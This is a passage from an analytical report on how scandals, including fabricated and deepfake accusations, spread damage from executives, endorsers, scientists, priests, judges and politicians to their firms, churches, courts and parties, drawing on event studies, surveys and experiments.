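Firms in "shady" industries, which are less likely to comply with federal rules, lost less value after an accusation, according to Drexel University's *Sex, Lies and Indiscretions by Executives Can Cost Their Firms Millions*. Such firms may deliberately hire managers with low integrity, so a scandal would surprise investors less.

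A scandal costs a firm more when it surprises investors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm is worth $100 million with an honest chief executive and $90 million with a dishonest one. If investors see a 10% chance of dishonesty, they value the firm at $99 million, and a scandal that fully convinces them costs it $9 million. If they already see a 60% chance, they value it at $94 million, and the same scandal costs it only $4 million. The firm ends up worth $90 million either way, but in the second case its value already reflected most of the loss.

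Pelosi's opponents reacted to the fake of her in much the same way, since their ratings of her had little room to fall. A small drop in a share price can therefore mean that investors never trusted the firm's managers. This differs from containment, where investors lose faith in the executive but not in the firm.

### What a share price measures

A share price is roughly a forecast of the profits that will eventually reach shareholders. A scandal can lower that forecast for many reasons, and only some of them involve trust. Walkling lists legal bills, severance pay and lost opportunities alongside the damage to reputation. He and his colleagues attribute much of the loss to reputation, but they infer this from investors' behaviour and did not survey the public.

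The chance that the chief executive will leave can move the share price by itself. Suppose investors believe that losing an admired chief executive would cut a firm's value by 20%, and a scandal raises the chance of losing them by 10 percentage points. The shares should fall by 2%, even if everyone trusts the firm as much as before. Chapman (2026) reported in *Internal probe into CEO Jensen Huang and 'foreign intelligence'* that when Nvidia's shares fell, the analyst Dan Ives called Huang "not replaceable" and saw a small chance that he would leave. Ives also expected politicians to look harder at China and chip restrictions, which would hurt Nvidia whether or not people thought it was honest.

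Conversely, a firm whose customers have nowhere else to go could lose a great deal of public trust but hardly any profit, so its share price would barely move.

For these reasons, a 4.1% fall in market value can't be compared with the effect sizes for parties and governments, or sensibly converted into a transfer ratio.

### Tiger Woods's sponsors and their rivals

A celebrity endorser has a looser connection to a firm than an executive does, because the endorser lends the firm fame but doesn't run it. The best-known case is the scandal over golfer Tiger Woods's extramarital affairs, which broke in late 2009. Knittel and Stango (2014) estimated in *Celebrity Endorsements, Firm Value, and Reputation Risk* that his sponsors lost more than 2% of their market value in the 10 to 15 trading days after it began. Most of the loss fell on Electronic Arts, Nike and PepsiCo, which owns Gatorade. Knittel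 and Stango's first estimate put the cost to shareholders at up to $12 billion, according to UC Davis' *Tiger Woods Scandal Cost Shareholders up to $12 Billion*.

Some rivals gained at the sponsors' expense, a contrast effect between firms. Rivals that also relied heavily on celebrities did worse than those that didn't. Knittel and Stango's explanation is that the scandal alerted investors to the risk of tying any brand to a star.

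But Hood (2012), in *The Tiger Woods scandal*, found no statistically significant loss for the sponsors, whichever days the calculation included, though the test results varied greatly with the choice of days.

This disagreement is not surprising, because a single scandal gives researchers little data. If a large firm's abnormal return typically strays 1% from zero each day, chance movements over 15 days typically add up to nearly 4%. The average for three such firms would still stray by about 2.2%. Knittel and Stango also found that the sponsors' losses were largest on the days when people searched Google most for news of how the scandal affected endorsements. This makes chance a less likely explanation, although falling share prices may have prompted some of the searches.

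Kleine, Friederich and Paul (2024), in *Celebrity Endorser Scandals and Competitor Firm Value*, pooled 121 endorser scandals from 1981 to 2015 to reduce the effect of chance. From two days before the news to five days after it, sponsors lost an average of 1.13% and their direct competitors lost an average of 0.37%, about a third as much.

The researchers also interviewed five senior analysts and investors, who said that markets rarely examine the details of such minor events and tend to mark down the whole industry. This resembles the inclusion/exclusion model, with a firm in place of a politician and an industry in place of a party. In this larger sample, a rival's own use of celebrities made no clear difference.

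Competitors of the hardest-hit sponsors lost 1.07%, while competitors of the other sponsors gained 0.34%, too little to distinguish from zero. Kleine and colleagues conclude that a bigger loss for the sponsor spreads more to its competitors. Part of this pattern may have nothing to do with scandals, though, because their event study removes movements of the whole market but not those of a single industry. If the price of sugar jumps in the week of a scandal, shares in a drinks company and its rivals will fall together. This matters less for the overall loss of 0.37%, because good and bad weeks for an industry should roughly cancel out over 121 scandals.

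### False news about firms

One of the clearest tests of false news happened by accident. On 8 September 2008, an old news story about the 2002 bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced online, and investors thought the company had gone bankrupt again. The shares lost as much as 76% within minutes, before the exchange halted trading. They rebounded once the mistake came to light but still closed 11.2% down, according to *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011).

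Carvalho and colleagues used movements in the stock market, airline shares and the oil price to estimate how United's shares would have moved without the story. The shares took until the seventh day to return to the estimated level. Shares in four other big American airlines, which the article was not about, fell 26% to 32% at their lowest and ended the day down 2.5% to 5.3%. Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper (2014) estimated that airlines and United's suppliers lost $4.2 billion in value. They found that the other firms rebounded after the retraction, and that the effect on United lasted four days.

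A fabricated scandal about an executive would probably take longer to clear up than the false report of United's bankruptcy. United could show at once that it had not filed, but an executive cannot easily prove that a private conversation never took place. The police took three months to announce that the Pikesville recording was not authentic.

Markets correct errors in a way that public opinion does not, because anyone who realises a story is false can profit by buying the shares while they are cheap. This works less well when a false story can still do damage. An investor who is certain a clip is fake may still sell, expecting customers to believe it or the board to drop the executive.

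Many of the deliberate fakes that researchers have studied were favorable to the firm. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019), in *Fake News*, examined 171 articles from a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigation. Small companies had paid for the articles to promote their shares on investment websites. The articles raised the smallest firms' share prices by an average of 8% over six months, and the whole gain then disappeared within a year. The researchers found no effect on large firms' prices. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, which also used the SEC's crackdown, found that fake articles drew more attention than legitimate ones but that the market appeared to price them correctly.

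The revelation of the fraud also harmed the websites. After the SEC's announcement, trading that followed articles on these sites fell by 5.2%, even when the articles were honest. In the later version of the research, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (2023), the drop for small firms was 23.5%. Trading also fell after articles on a competing website that the SEC had not investigated, but not after articles in *The Wall Street Journal* or *The New York Times*. Readers used the words "fake" and "fraud" more often in their comments, but those words did not help identify which articles were fake. Readers had become warier but no better at recognizing fake articles, so truthful writers on the same sites lost influence.

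Negative stories resemble a fabricated scandal more closely than promotional articles do. In *The ripple effect*, Fedorova, Ledyaeva and Stepanov (2026) found that negative fake news significantly affects short-term share returns, especially when the shares are hard to trade or the market is already uncertain. Their study and the evidence from promotional articles both suggest that large, heavily traded firms are better protected, at least against false stories that investors can check.

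### Deepfakes of executives

In most documented deepfakes of executives, criminals imitate the executive to get money from staff or investors, not to accuse the executive of wrongdoing. In early 2024, an employee of a multinational firm in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video conference in which every other participant was fake, according to Impakter. The law firm Torys (2025) describes similar failed attempts on an advertising agency and a luxury car company. Other deepfakes target people outside the firm, such as a fake video of the head of the Bombay Stock Exchange offering stock tips to the public, according to the OECD's *Bombay Stock Exchange Warns of Fraudulent Deepfake Video Scam* (2026).

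These frauds differ from fabricated scandals because they work only if people trust the executive, so the criminal has no reason to damage the executive's name. The firm may lose money or look careless, but nobody thinks worse of it because of something its chief executive seemed to do.

Other fakes use a famous face for political ends. CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) describes clips in which a fake version of Alibaba's founder mixes praise for Singapore with false claims about it. The clips could embarrass Ma, but they misrepresent Singapore more than him.

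Fakes that discredit an executive have been slower to appear than some people expected. In 2024, a lawyer told Fortune that a deepfake scandal about a chief executive would eventually push down a company's share price before the truth came out. In March 2026, Richardson's *Boards aren't ready for the AI age* still presented such a video as hypothetical, and the actual cases it described were attempts to steal money.

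The following month, CSO Online's *The deepfake dilemma* (2026) described a real case in which a former employee made deepfakes of company leaders making inflammatory remarks and sent them directly to the firm's business partners. The man behind the Pikesville recording also worked for the institution and had a quarrel with it. The article does not name the firm or say whether any partner left, so the case shows that such attacks happen but not how much damage they do.

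The 4.1% average loss from accusations against chief executives is a starting point for estimating the cost, which would be about $205 million for a firm worth $5 billion. A fake would probably do less damage, because many of the real accusations came with an arrest or a lawsuit, which investors have more reason to believe than a clip of unknown origin. Most of the loss should also be temporary if somebody exposes the fake quickly. An especially lurid or well-timed clip could still do more harm than the average accusation.

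People can also take a realistic deepfake of an executive in a scandalous situation as a joke. After the news about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, AI-made clips put him into Bollywood musicals and a gangster plot, and showed him and Donald Trump falling into a Chinese honey trap in a bar. The clips drew millions of views, and many circulated without AI labels, but people mostly laughed at them, according to *Jensen Huang, meet Bollywood. AI parody clips of Nvidia ex-boss spark titters* (2026). The Danish fact-checking site Tjekdet carried the same story in *AI-videoer med skandaleramt direktør og kinesiske spioner får millioner til at grine* (2026). Huang had already left the job by then, and investors had had more than two weeks to react to the real reports, so Nvidia's share price can't show whether the jokes did further harm.

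## From scientists, judges and officials to the bodies they serve

Scientific fields, churches, courts and central banks depend on a reputation for expertise, impartiality or moral seriousness, and a scandal about one member can put that reputation in doubt. They have no candidates on a ballot and no share price that reflects what people think of them, so researchers have measured the damage with opinion surveys, church attendance, donations and experiments. None of these studies used a deepfake, and several of the accusations were true.

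### The stolen climate emails

In November 2009, a hacker broke into servers at the Climatic Research Unit of the University of East Anglia, in England, and spread thousands of its scientists' emails online. People who denied climate change picked out the most inflammatory-sounding lines and presented them out of context as proof of a vast conspiracy, according to The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?* Several inquiries later cleared the scientists of fraud, though the one the university commissioned criticised both the scientists and the university for a lack of openness.

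The emails were genuine, so this was not strictly a fabricated scandal. But the accusation of fraud was false, and the quotations misled readers much as a false caption misleads viewers of a real clip. Critics also used the words of a few researchers against a whole field, which makes the case the closest precedent for a fake that damages an institution through its members.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared nationally representative surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010. Belief in climate change, worry about it and trust in scientists all fell significantly between the two surveys. The researchers concluded that the Climategate emails significantly affected belief and trust, and that trust fell mainly among people with conservative politics or a strongly individualistic outlook. Americans overall still trusted scientists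 more than any other source of information about global warming.

It is hard to tell how much of the decline the emails caused. Leiserowitz and colleagues also considered other possible causes, including the poor economy, a new administration and Congress, shrinking media coverage and an abnormal winter. The concentration of losses among conservatives doesn't rule these out, because a new Democratic president who wanted climate legislation could have put off the same people. An earlier working paper, also called *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, dates the later survey to December 2009 and January 2010, only weeks after the theft and before the inquiries reported.

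This pattern is the reverse of the one in the Pelosi experiments, where a fake hurt her most among her own supporters. Opponents of climate policy may have had more trust to lose, because in 2008 many probably disliked what climate scientists were saying but still assumed the scientists were honest.

The individuals' conduct can explain only a small part of the loss, since the inquiries found no fraud. The university's secretiveness may have added to the loss. The attack already under way probably mattered most, because sceptics were waiting for something like this. The accusation also concerned the scientists' work rather than their private lives, so anyone who believed it had a reason to doubt the whole field's results.

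By late 2012, 78% of Americans thought temperatures were rising, and four in five expected climate change to be a serious problem if nothing was done, according to an Associated Press poll. The biggest change was among people who did not trust what scientists say, according to Legal Planet's *Attitudes Toward Climate Change and Environmental Science* (2012). This is encouraging for the science but only weak evidence that scientists regained their standing, because if belief rose most among people who still distrusted them, something other than renewed trust was probably persuading the public.

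### Accusations against Catholic priests

The largest study of lasting damage to an institution concerns sexual abuse by Catholic clergy in the United States. For *Losing my religion*, Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015) collected 3,024 scandals from 1980 to 2010, recording where each one occurred and when a newspaper first reported it. Their method is also called an event study, but it follows zip codes (postal districts) over many years instead of share prices over a few days. It compares places with and without a scandal, before and after the news. The two groups followed nearly the same trends before the news.

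The table gives the average effect of one scandal on the zip code where it occurred.

| What the researchers measured | Up to 3 years after | 4 or more years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of Catholic schools | −1.8% (significant only by a looser test) | −5.3% |
| Employees of religious organisations, all faiths | −1.1% (not significant) | −3.0% |
| Charitable gifts that taxpayers itemised | −0.3% (not significant) | −1.3% |
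| Employees of social services | −3.2% | −3.6% |

Catholics made up about 30% of the population in the affected counties, so a 3% fall in religious employment implies a fall of about 9% among Catholics. Surveys also show that, in the long run, a scandal made people raised as Catholics 12.2 percentage points less likely to attend services more than once a month, from an average of 61%. The true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 21 points. The losses had not reversed ten years later.

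Bottan and Perez-Truglia estimate that the scandals reduced charitable giving by about $2.36 billion a year, while lawsuits and other direct costs totalled about $3 billion over 40 years. The researchers found no significant drop in belief in God or an afterlife, and could rule out one as large as the drop in church attendance. People withdrew from the organisation while keeping the faith it teaches, so damage can stop at one level of an institution.

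Most of the damage was also local. In neighbouring zip codes the effects on schools and religious employment were less than half as large, and farther away they almost disappeared. But this method, like the one in Kelly and Tilley's study of British MPs' expenses, misses any loss that national news caused everywhere at once, so the Church's total loss may be larger than the local figures show.

The study separates reactions to the accused priest from reactions to his parish. In 1,125 of the scandals, the place was where the priest worked when the news came out. In the other 1,899, it was where the abuse had allegedly happened, often decades earlier. Some places fell into both groups. A parish could therefore suffer a scandal over a priest who had left long before, or over abuse that had happened in another town. The long-term effects were similar in both cases, so the main explanation can't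 be that parishioners were avoiding one man. It can't be lawsuits either, because only the places of alleged abuse faced them.

The remaining explanation is anger at the Church, but we cannot tell from the study whether people were angry about the abuse or about the bishops' handling of it. The two were hard to separate after January 2002, when The Boston Globe reported on John Geoghan, a priest whom the archdiocese had moved between parishes despite complaints about him. There is little sign that an outside campaign against the Church drove the results, because a general campaign would not have reduced attendance in one zip code but not the next.

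Some of the people who left went to other churches. In the first three years after a scandal, the share of people raised Catholic who called themselves Catholic fell by 14.2 percentage points, and the share who belonged to another religion rose by 9.9 points. Most later ended up with no religion. Hungerman estimated in *Substitution and Stigma* that the scandals sent more than $3 billion in donations to other faiths. Baptist churches gained significantly, while the Episcopal Church, whose services look much more like Catholic ones, did not. The inclusion/exclusion model would predict this if people saw the Episcopal Church as similar enough to share the blame and the Baptists as different enough to look better by comparison. The donations alone can't confirm this explanation, since people may have gone where friends invited them.

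### Experiments with accused judges

Courts have no army, and US federal judges are not elected, so courts rely on people to obey rulings even when they dislike them. Specific support for a court is approval of its judges and rulings, while diffuse support is loyalty to the court itself. In *Your Honor's Misdeeds*, Boston, Kassow and colleagues ran three experiments in 2020 to test whether scandals about judges reduce either kind of support.

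The first two experiments presented stories about a judge. Only some participants saw an allegation of an ethical, sexual or financial scandal, which the researchers modelled on real cases. The third experiment described a real Supreme Court ruling and named as its author either Brett Kavanaugh, whom several women had accused of sexual misconduct during his 2018 confirmation, or Neil Gorsuch, who had faced no such accusations. Kavanaugh denied the allegations. Participants then answered six questions about the legitimacy of the courts, which the researchers combined into a score from 0 to 1.

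| Who the story concerned | Comparison | Approval of the judge or ruling | Loyalty to the courts (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Supreme Court nominee, later confirmed (about 1,400 people) | The same nominee without a scandal | Down 24 to 46 points | Down 0.02 to 0.04 |
| A sitting appeals judge who refuses to step down (about 1,650) | The same judge staying on despite cancer | Down 24 to 29 points | Down 0.02 to 0.05 |
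| The justice who wrote a ruling (about 850) | Gorsuch as author instead of Kavanaugh | Up 6 points (not significant) | Up 0.03 (not significant) |

The only statistically significant loss in the last column was the 0.05 drop after a sexual scandal about the appeals judge. Boston and colleagues conclude that the public punishes the judge but not the institution, whether or not the judge comes from the participant's own political side.

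All six scandal stories also lowered loyalty to the courts a little, by 0.03 on average, so the damage was not quite contained to the judges. If the loyalty scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which fits the pattern of significant and non-significant results, each experiment could reliably detect only a loss of at least about 0.06. The average loss would then be an effect size of about 0.09. The judges' own approval fell by about 30 points on average, an effect size of roughly 0.6. The ratio of the two, about 0.15, is very close to the 0.16 and 0.12 from the German experiments by Halmburger and colleagues. The six results aren't independent, because the three stories in each experiment share one comparison group, so chance may have pushed several of them in the same direction.

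The comparison with the appeals judge has another weakness. A judge who keeps working through cancer is likely to win sympathy, so part of the 24-to-29-point gap may reflect admiration for the ill judge rather than disgust at the accused one. This would overstate the accused judge's own loss and understate the transfer ratio.

Reading one article is also very different from following years of news. Gibson, a political scientist who has long studied loyalty to the Supreme Court, describes it as a reservoir of goodwill that drains slowly. In his experiment, people read about an imaginary ruling that either legalised or outlawed nearly all abortions. Their satisfaction with the Court's rulings changed significantly, but their loyalty hardly changed. Yet after the Court's real abortion decision in 2022, *Dobbs v. Jackson*, loyalty fell sharply and was still low in October 2023, when 46% of Americans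 gave no supportive answer to any of the six standard questions. A survey experiment can therefore show almost no loss of loyalty from a kind of event that greatly reduces it in reality, and the experiments on accused judges might also understate the damage.

### The Supreme Court since Kavanaugh and Thomas

Real accusations against justices are harder to study because the Court is always in some political fight. Carrington and French (2021), in *One Bad Apple Spoils the Bunch*, surveyed Americans soon after the Senate confirmed Kavanaugh and found that people who felt more negative about him were much more likely to want to reform the Court. That could simply mean that Democrats disliked both Kavanaugh and the Court, so the researchers added an experiment with a hypothetical nominee. Its results supported the idea that dislike of the justice came before the desire for reform.

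A reply, *Modern Judicial Confirmation Hearings and Institutional Support for the Supreme Court*, attributes the damage to the partisan hearings rather than the nominee's behaviour. The researchers tracked opinion for ten weeks after the confirmation and found that the gap between the parties' support for the Court shrank. If Kavanaugh's appointment had damaged the Court's standing, the gap should have lasted, since he was still there. But in ten weeks people could have stopped thinking about the scandal without forgiving it.

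In April 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Justice Clarence Thomas had accepted years of lavish trips from Harlan Crow, a wealthy Republican donor, without disclosing them. A poll by Marquette Law School (2023) found that 41% of adults approved of the Supreme Court that May, down from 47% in January. KRDO reported that this was the school's first survey since the ProPublica story. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Approval Slides Amid Thomas Ethics Controversies* (2023) reported that only one person in four expressed strong confidence in the Court, the lowest share since the polls began in 2019.

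The headline makes it look as if the scandal caused the drop, but according to SSRS, the firm that conducts the poll, approval had already fallen to the low to mid 40s in March, a few weeks before ProPublica published its report. Marquette Law School interviewed 1,010 people in May, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, and two polls of that size can differ by about 5 points by chance. The part of the drop that came after the report is therefore too small to distinguish from chance.

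Later movements were just as large. SSRS's *New Marquette Law School Poll national survey finds upturn in approval* reports that approval of the Court rose from 40% in February 2024 to 47% in March. It had fallen from 54% in March 2022 to 38% that July, after *Dobbs*. The Court's own ruling seems to have reduced approval far more than anything a single justice did, as one would expect if people hold an institution responsible mainly for what it does as an institution.

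The Court's handling of the reports about Thomas is hard to assess from the polls. After months of criticism it published its first ethics code, but *The Behavioral Case for Supreme Court Ethics Reform* describes the code's opening as defensive and argues that the code hardly ended the crisis. The 40% approval figure came about three months after the code appeared, so the code brought no quick recovery.

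YouGov's *How Americans feel about Clarence Thomas gifts*, a poll taken after the first reports, found that 55% of respondents thought it at least somewhat common for justices to accept gifts without disclosing them, and 63% thought the same of judges in general. Without the same question from before the scandal, we can't tell whether suspicion spread from Thomas to other judges or Americans had always assumed this. A Senate Judiciary Committee report later accused Justice Antonin Scalia of establishing the practice of accepting undisclosed luxury travel. Accusations against several justices over many years are harder to blame on one person.

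A scandal may also affect the Court differently today than it did in the experiments. Boston and colleagues ran theirs in 2020, when Marquette Law School's polling had approval of the Court near a peak of 66%. Lotz (2026), in *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS*, reported that Gallup found 34% approving and 61% disapproving in September 2026, tying the record for disapproval. Trust in the judicial branch was also at or near a record low, according to Jones (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Begins Term With Historically Low Ratings*. Boston and colleagues suspect that a scandal would do more damage to an institution with less goodwill. It could also do less, because people who have given up on a court have little support left to withdraw. They cite a study of Missouri's supreme court in the 1980s that found both reactions. Some residents were "cynical bystanders", indifferent to a scandal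 there, while others saw the court as illegitimate and wanted reforms.

### Trust in a central bank

Central banks would be a useful comparison, because they are unelected and much of their power depends on people believing what they say about inflation. Researchers do not seem to have measured how a scandal about one official affects trust in a central bank. Binder, Couture and Smit (2025), in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve*, found that in every year from 2001 to 2023, trust in the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was highest among people from the president's party. The effect of a scandal that broke near a change of president would therefore be difficult to measure, because trust would also be shifting for unrelated reasons.

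Comparing the parties would not solve the problem either. In 2025, after a Republican president took office, Republicans still trusted the Federal Reserve less than Democrats did, which broke the pattern of the previous two decades. Using the old pattern to predict trust without a scandal would have given the wrong answer. Comparing postal with polling-station votes in the German mask affair avoided this problem because both groups lived through the same politics. For a central bank, the nearest equivalent would be a survey that happened to be under way when the accusation broke.

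### One public face or several

The averaging rule from the restaurant-inspection example implies that an institution with one well-known member should lose more than one with several. These cases loosely fit this. Most people probably couldn't have named any climate scientist in 2009, so the scientists whose emails were stolen may have been the only ones they knew of. A parish often has a single priest whom everyone knows, and the Church's losses were concentrated in the parishes where the scandals occurred.

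Americans see the nine Supreme Court justices very differently. In a 2024 Annenberg School for Communication survey of 3,000 people, most thought at least one justice should face an ethics investigation, but they disagreed on which one. A Democrat who thinks badly of Thomas can still think well of a liberal justice, and a Republican can do the reverse. This gives people on each side a reason to keep valuing the Court, or at least part of it, when one justice is in trouble.

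But these cases differ in more than the number of public faces. The accusations against priests were graver than those in the other cases, and there were thousands of them. The experiments with judges offer a slightly fairer comparison, since a Supreme Court nominee would become one of nine justices while an appeals judge is one of many. Loyalty to the courts fell by about the same small amount in both, but the stories and samples also differed, so rank could still matter.

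The obvious gap in the evidence is bodies that the public identifies with one person, such as a regulator known only through its director. The parish is the closest case here, but a scandal is unlikely to affect a national agency in the same way, because few people meet its director every week and they can't easily switch to another agency.

### Which of these losses a false accusation could cause

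The clergy study's long-term estimates are probably too high for an invented accusation. Bottan and Perez-Truglia measured the effect of news reports, counting each accusation from the day a newspaper printed it, whether or not it was true. They found that most of the effects on schools, religious employment and giving grew over the first few years, and they attribute part of this growth to later news, such as further proof, new victims and legal sanctions. An invented accusation should produce less of that news. If somebody exposes the fake early, the figures for the first three years are a better guide than the lasting ones, and several of those early figures are too small to distinguish from zero.

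The 14.2-point fall in Catholic affiliation came sooner, within three years. Church attendance did not fall in that time, probably because those who left were trying other churches. A false accusation could therefore still drive some people out of the Church before anyone disproves it, and the study provides no evidence that they would return.

In the climate case, a measurable loss of trust coincided with an accusation that the inquiries rejected. The role of an audience that already wanted to believe the accusation carries over to AI fabrications. A fake about a scientist or official will probably do most of its damage where critics have been making the same charge for years, as they had against climate scientists. The exact size of the loss doesn't carry over, because the accusation's effect can't be separated from the effects of the recession and the new administration.

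The judge experiments most closely resemble the first hours of a successful fake, when people believe a story and have heard nothing against it. On that evidence, the person could lose about a third of the public's approval while the court loses very little. This reassuring result applies mainly to private misbehaviour, which is how Boston and colleagues define a scandal. A faked recording of a judge agreeing to fix a case would make the judge appear to have corrupted the court's own work. People who believed it would have reason to question every ruling that judge had signed, and the colleagues who signed them too.

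## Whether the institution defends, suspends or drops the person

In most of the experiments, including those with accused judges, people read an accusation and then rated the institution, which had not responded. A real institution has to respond, often within hours, and its response gives the public new information. Parents may reasonably assume that a school knows something they don't when it removes its principal, and also when it defends the principal, unless they think it would defend anyone.

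*Partisanship versus principles* tested how 3,531 US voters responded when parties condemned a corrupt politician. Voters punished the politician significantly more when the politician's own party condemned the corruption. Condemnation by the opposing party had a weaker effect. The pattern was the same among Republicans and Democrats. A party that condemns a member over a fabricated scandal would therefore probably lose that member more votes, though the result doesn't show how the condemnation affects the party itself.

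### Choosing when the evidence may be fake

Suppose a clip shows a museum's director promising to exhibit a collector's paintings in return for a bribe. The director says the clip is a deepfake, and the board doesn't know whether that is true. The table uses invented figures for the museum's costs, which cover lost donations, legal bills and the search for a new director.

| The board's choice | The clip is genuine | The clip is fake |
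| --- | --- | --- |
| Defend the director | The museum has vouched for a corrupt director: $1,000,000 | The museum was right, but some donors left while they believed the clip: $100,000 |
| Drop the director | The museum loses some donors and a corrupt director: $300,000 | The museum has sacked an innocent person and seemed to confirm the accusation: $800,000 |

If the board sees a 30% chance that the clip is genuine, defending the director has an expected cost of 0.3 × $1,000,000 + 0.7 × $100,000, or $370,000. Dropping the director has an expected cost of 0.3 × $300,000 + 0.7 × $800,000, or $650,000, so the board should defend. At 50% the expected costs are equal, and above 50% dropping the director is cheaper.

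These figures leave out the harm to the director. If the board counts the ruin of an innocent person's career as a further $1 million loss, the dividing line moves from 50% to about 71%. A board that looks only at its own losses will therefore sack some people who have almost an even chance of being innocent.

The estimated probability that a clip is forged shouldn't depend only on how real it seems. A forgery is more likely when a colleague has a motive, as Dazhon Darien did at Pikesville, however good the recording sounds.

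The board can also suspend the person, and can reverse that decision later. Suppose suspension costs the museum $400,000 if the clip is genuine and $300,000 if it is fake, because nobody runs the museum properly during the inquiry. At a 30% chance that the clip is genuine, the expected cost is $330,000, slightly less than the cost of defending. With these numbers, suspension is the cheapest choice when that chance is between 25% and 83%, which covers most cases where the board doesn't know whether the clip is genuine.

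Suspension works less well if donors take it as an admission of guilt. If that doubles the cost of suspending an innocent director to $600,000, the range shrinks to between 45% and 67%. A long inquiry, such as the three-month one at Pikesville, has a similar effect.

### A model of parties and their suspect politicians

The museum's board doesn't know the truth and has no rival trying to destroy it, whereas political parties always have rivals and often know more about their members than voters do. *Political Scandal* (Dziuda and Howell, 2021) presents a formal model of this situation, in which the parties' incentives produce both real and fake scandals.

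The model has a voter, two political parties and an elected official who belongs to one of the parties. The parties have information about the official's conduct that the voter lacks. Either party can reveal misconduct, deny it or make a baseless accusation. The voter hears both parties and decides whether to remove the official. Each party weighs what it gains from keeping or removing the official against its reputation for honesty.

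The result depends on how far apart the parties are on policy. If they want similar policies, the official's party loses little by giving up a wrongdoer and its rivals gain little by inventing a charge, so both do better by being honest. As the parties move apart, holding the office matters more, so the official's party hides more real misconduct and its rivals make more false accusations.

This makes scandals both more common and less informative. The hypothetical example below, which is not from the paper, involves 100 officials, 20 of whom have done something wrong.

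| | Parties close together | Parties far apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilty officials whom rivals accuse | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Innocent officials whom rivals accuse | 4 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Chance that an accused official is guilty | 18 ÷ 22 = 82% | 19 ÷ 75 = 25% |

In the second column, an accusation raises the chance of guilt only from 20% to 25%, so a sensible voter largely ignores it. The voter also ignores the party's defence, because the party would have defended the official anyway. Condemnation by the official's own party carries more weight because it goes against the party's interest. This fits the finding that voters react most when a politician's own party condemns the corruption.

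In the model, when only the opposing party pushes a scandal, both parties lose reputation because voters conclude that neither cares much about the truth. The accused politician loses little. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, a politician whom voters already disliked may even gain if their own party vehemently denies the accusation.

Officials who know their party will always protect them also have less reason to behave well. But Dziuda and Howell point out that a place with many scandals doesn't necessarily have more misconduct, because rivals may be accusing people more often.

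Brandon Rottinghaus's book on US scandals since Watergate gives some support to the prediction about politicians. He finds that in a polarised country scandals only modestly reduce politicians' approval and survival in office, and that they sway fewer voters than in the past. This doesn't test the prediction that parties lose. In the German experiments by Halmburger and colleagues, the accused politician lost far more than politicians in general, but participants read a newspaper report and never saw two parties fighting over it.

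A deepfake fits the model imperfectly. In the model, a baseless accusation is one party's word against the other's, but a deepfake looks like evidence, so it should do more damage until voters learn how easily anyone can make one. In the first hours, the official's own party may also know no more than anyone else about whether the material is real, so it can't choose between honesty and a lie.

A school or museum has no opposing party, so the public has less reason to dismiss the accusation as politics, and the accused person probably loses more. The public also has less reason to dismiss the institution's verdict, which makes a wrong verdict more harmful.

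### Whether removing the person protects the institution

Institutions often drop an accused member, hoping to contain the damage. Germany's mask affair is a good test of this because the parties acted before two state elections. Five days before the elections, DW's *COVID corruption scandal hounds Angela Merkel's CDU/CSU* (2021) reported that Nikolas Löbel had left the CDU and given up his seat in parliament, and that Georg Nüsslein had left the CSU. Markus Blume, the CSU's general secretary, called Nüsslein's departure unavoidable, partly "to limit the damage on the party itself".

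It didn't limit the damage enough, as Leininger and Rudolph still estimate a loss of 4 points. On election night the CDU's general secretary said the scandal had "weighed heavily" on the campaign, according to The Local's *Merkel's conservatives suffer heavy losses in two German state elections* (2021). The estimate, which is based on postal votes, is better evidence because he had an obvious reason to blame disgraced former colleagues instead of the government's slow vaccination campaign.

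Dropping the men may still have helped. Nobody knows what the parties would have lost by keeping them, and it might have been 8 points. But if the estimate is roughly right, the case shows that an institution isn't necessarily safe once the person has gone.

The departures may have achieved little for several reasons. Both men belonged to the conservative alliance at the time of their alleged wrongdoing, so voters could still see them as representative of it. Nüsslein planned to keep his seat as an independent, which infuriated some CSU colleagues. DW reported that Robert Habeck, a leader of the Greens, tied the affair to the conservatives' 15 years in power and their closeness to business. The CDU had also recently chosen Philipp Amthor as its top candidate in another state, although he had received stock options from a company for which he lobbied. Voters who remembered that had reason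 to doubt that the party had become strict.

Adam Wolsky's *Scandal, Hypocrisy, and Resignation* is the only study here with experiments that isolate how removing a person affects their party. It used two real cases. About 500 Americans read about Tim Murphy, a Republican congressman who opposed abortion, and about 500 others read about John Conyers, a Democratic congressman who had supported laws to help victims of sexual assault. Random groups read about the basic scandal, the scandal and the hypocrisy, or both plus the news that party leaders had successfully pressed the man to resign. Participants then rated the parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

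Republicans who read about Murphy's affair rated their party at 62.3. Those who also read that he had pressed his mistress to have an abortion rated it at 56.9, though the difference could be due to chance. Adding the news of his resignation raised the rating by 8.9 points, to about 66. Among Democrats who read about Conyers, news of his resignation made no difference.

Wolsky suggests that Republicans care more about loyalty and so take more satisfaction in seeing a traitor punished. He also notes that the two stories differed in other ways. He doesn't discuss another difference, that the text said Murphy had admitted the affair, while several women had accused Conyers. Removing someone may reassure supporters more when the guilt is settled, though two stories can't establish this. The difference matters for fakes because a person in a deepfake will normally deny everything, and so is closer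 to Conyers.

Every participant in both experiments read about a scandal, so it's impossible to tell whether the Republican Party regained all it had lost or only some of it.

An institution's members also make their own decisions. *Politicians and Scandals that Damage the Party Brand* (2022) surveyed 2,133 UK local councillors about how they would react to a scandal they had no part in. The possible reactions included distancing themselves from their own party and pointing to similar scandals in other parties. A party's leaders may therefore defend someone while its councillors distance themselves.

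### The liar's dividend

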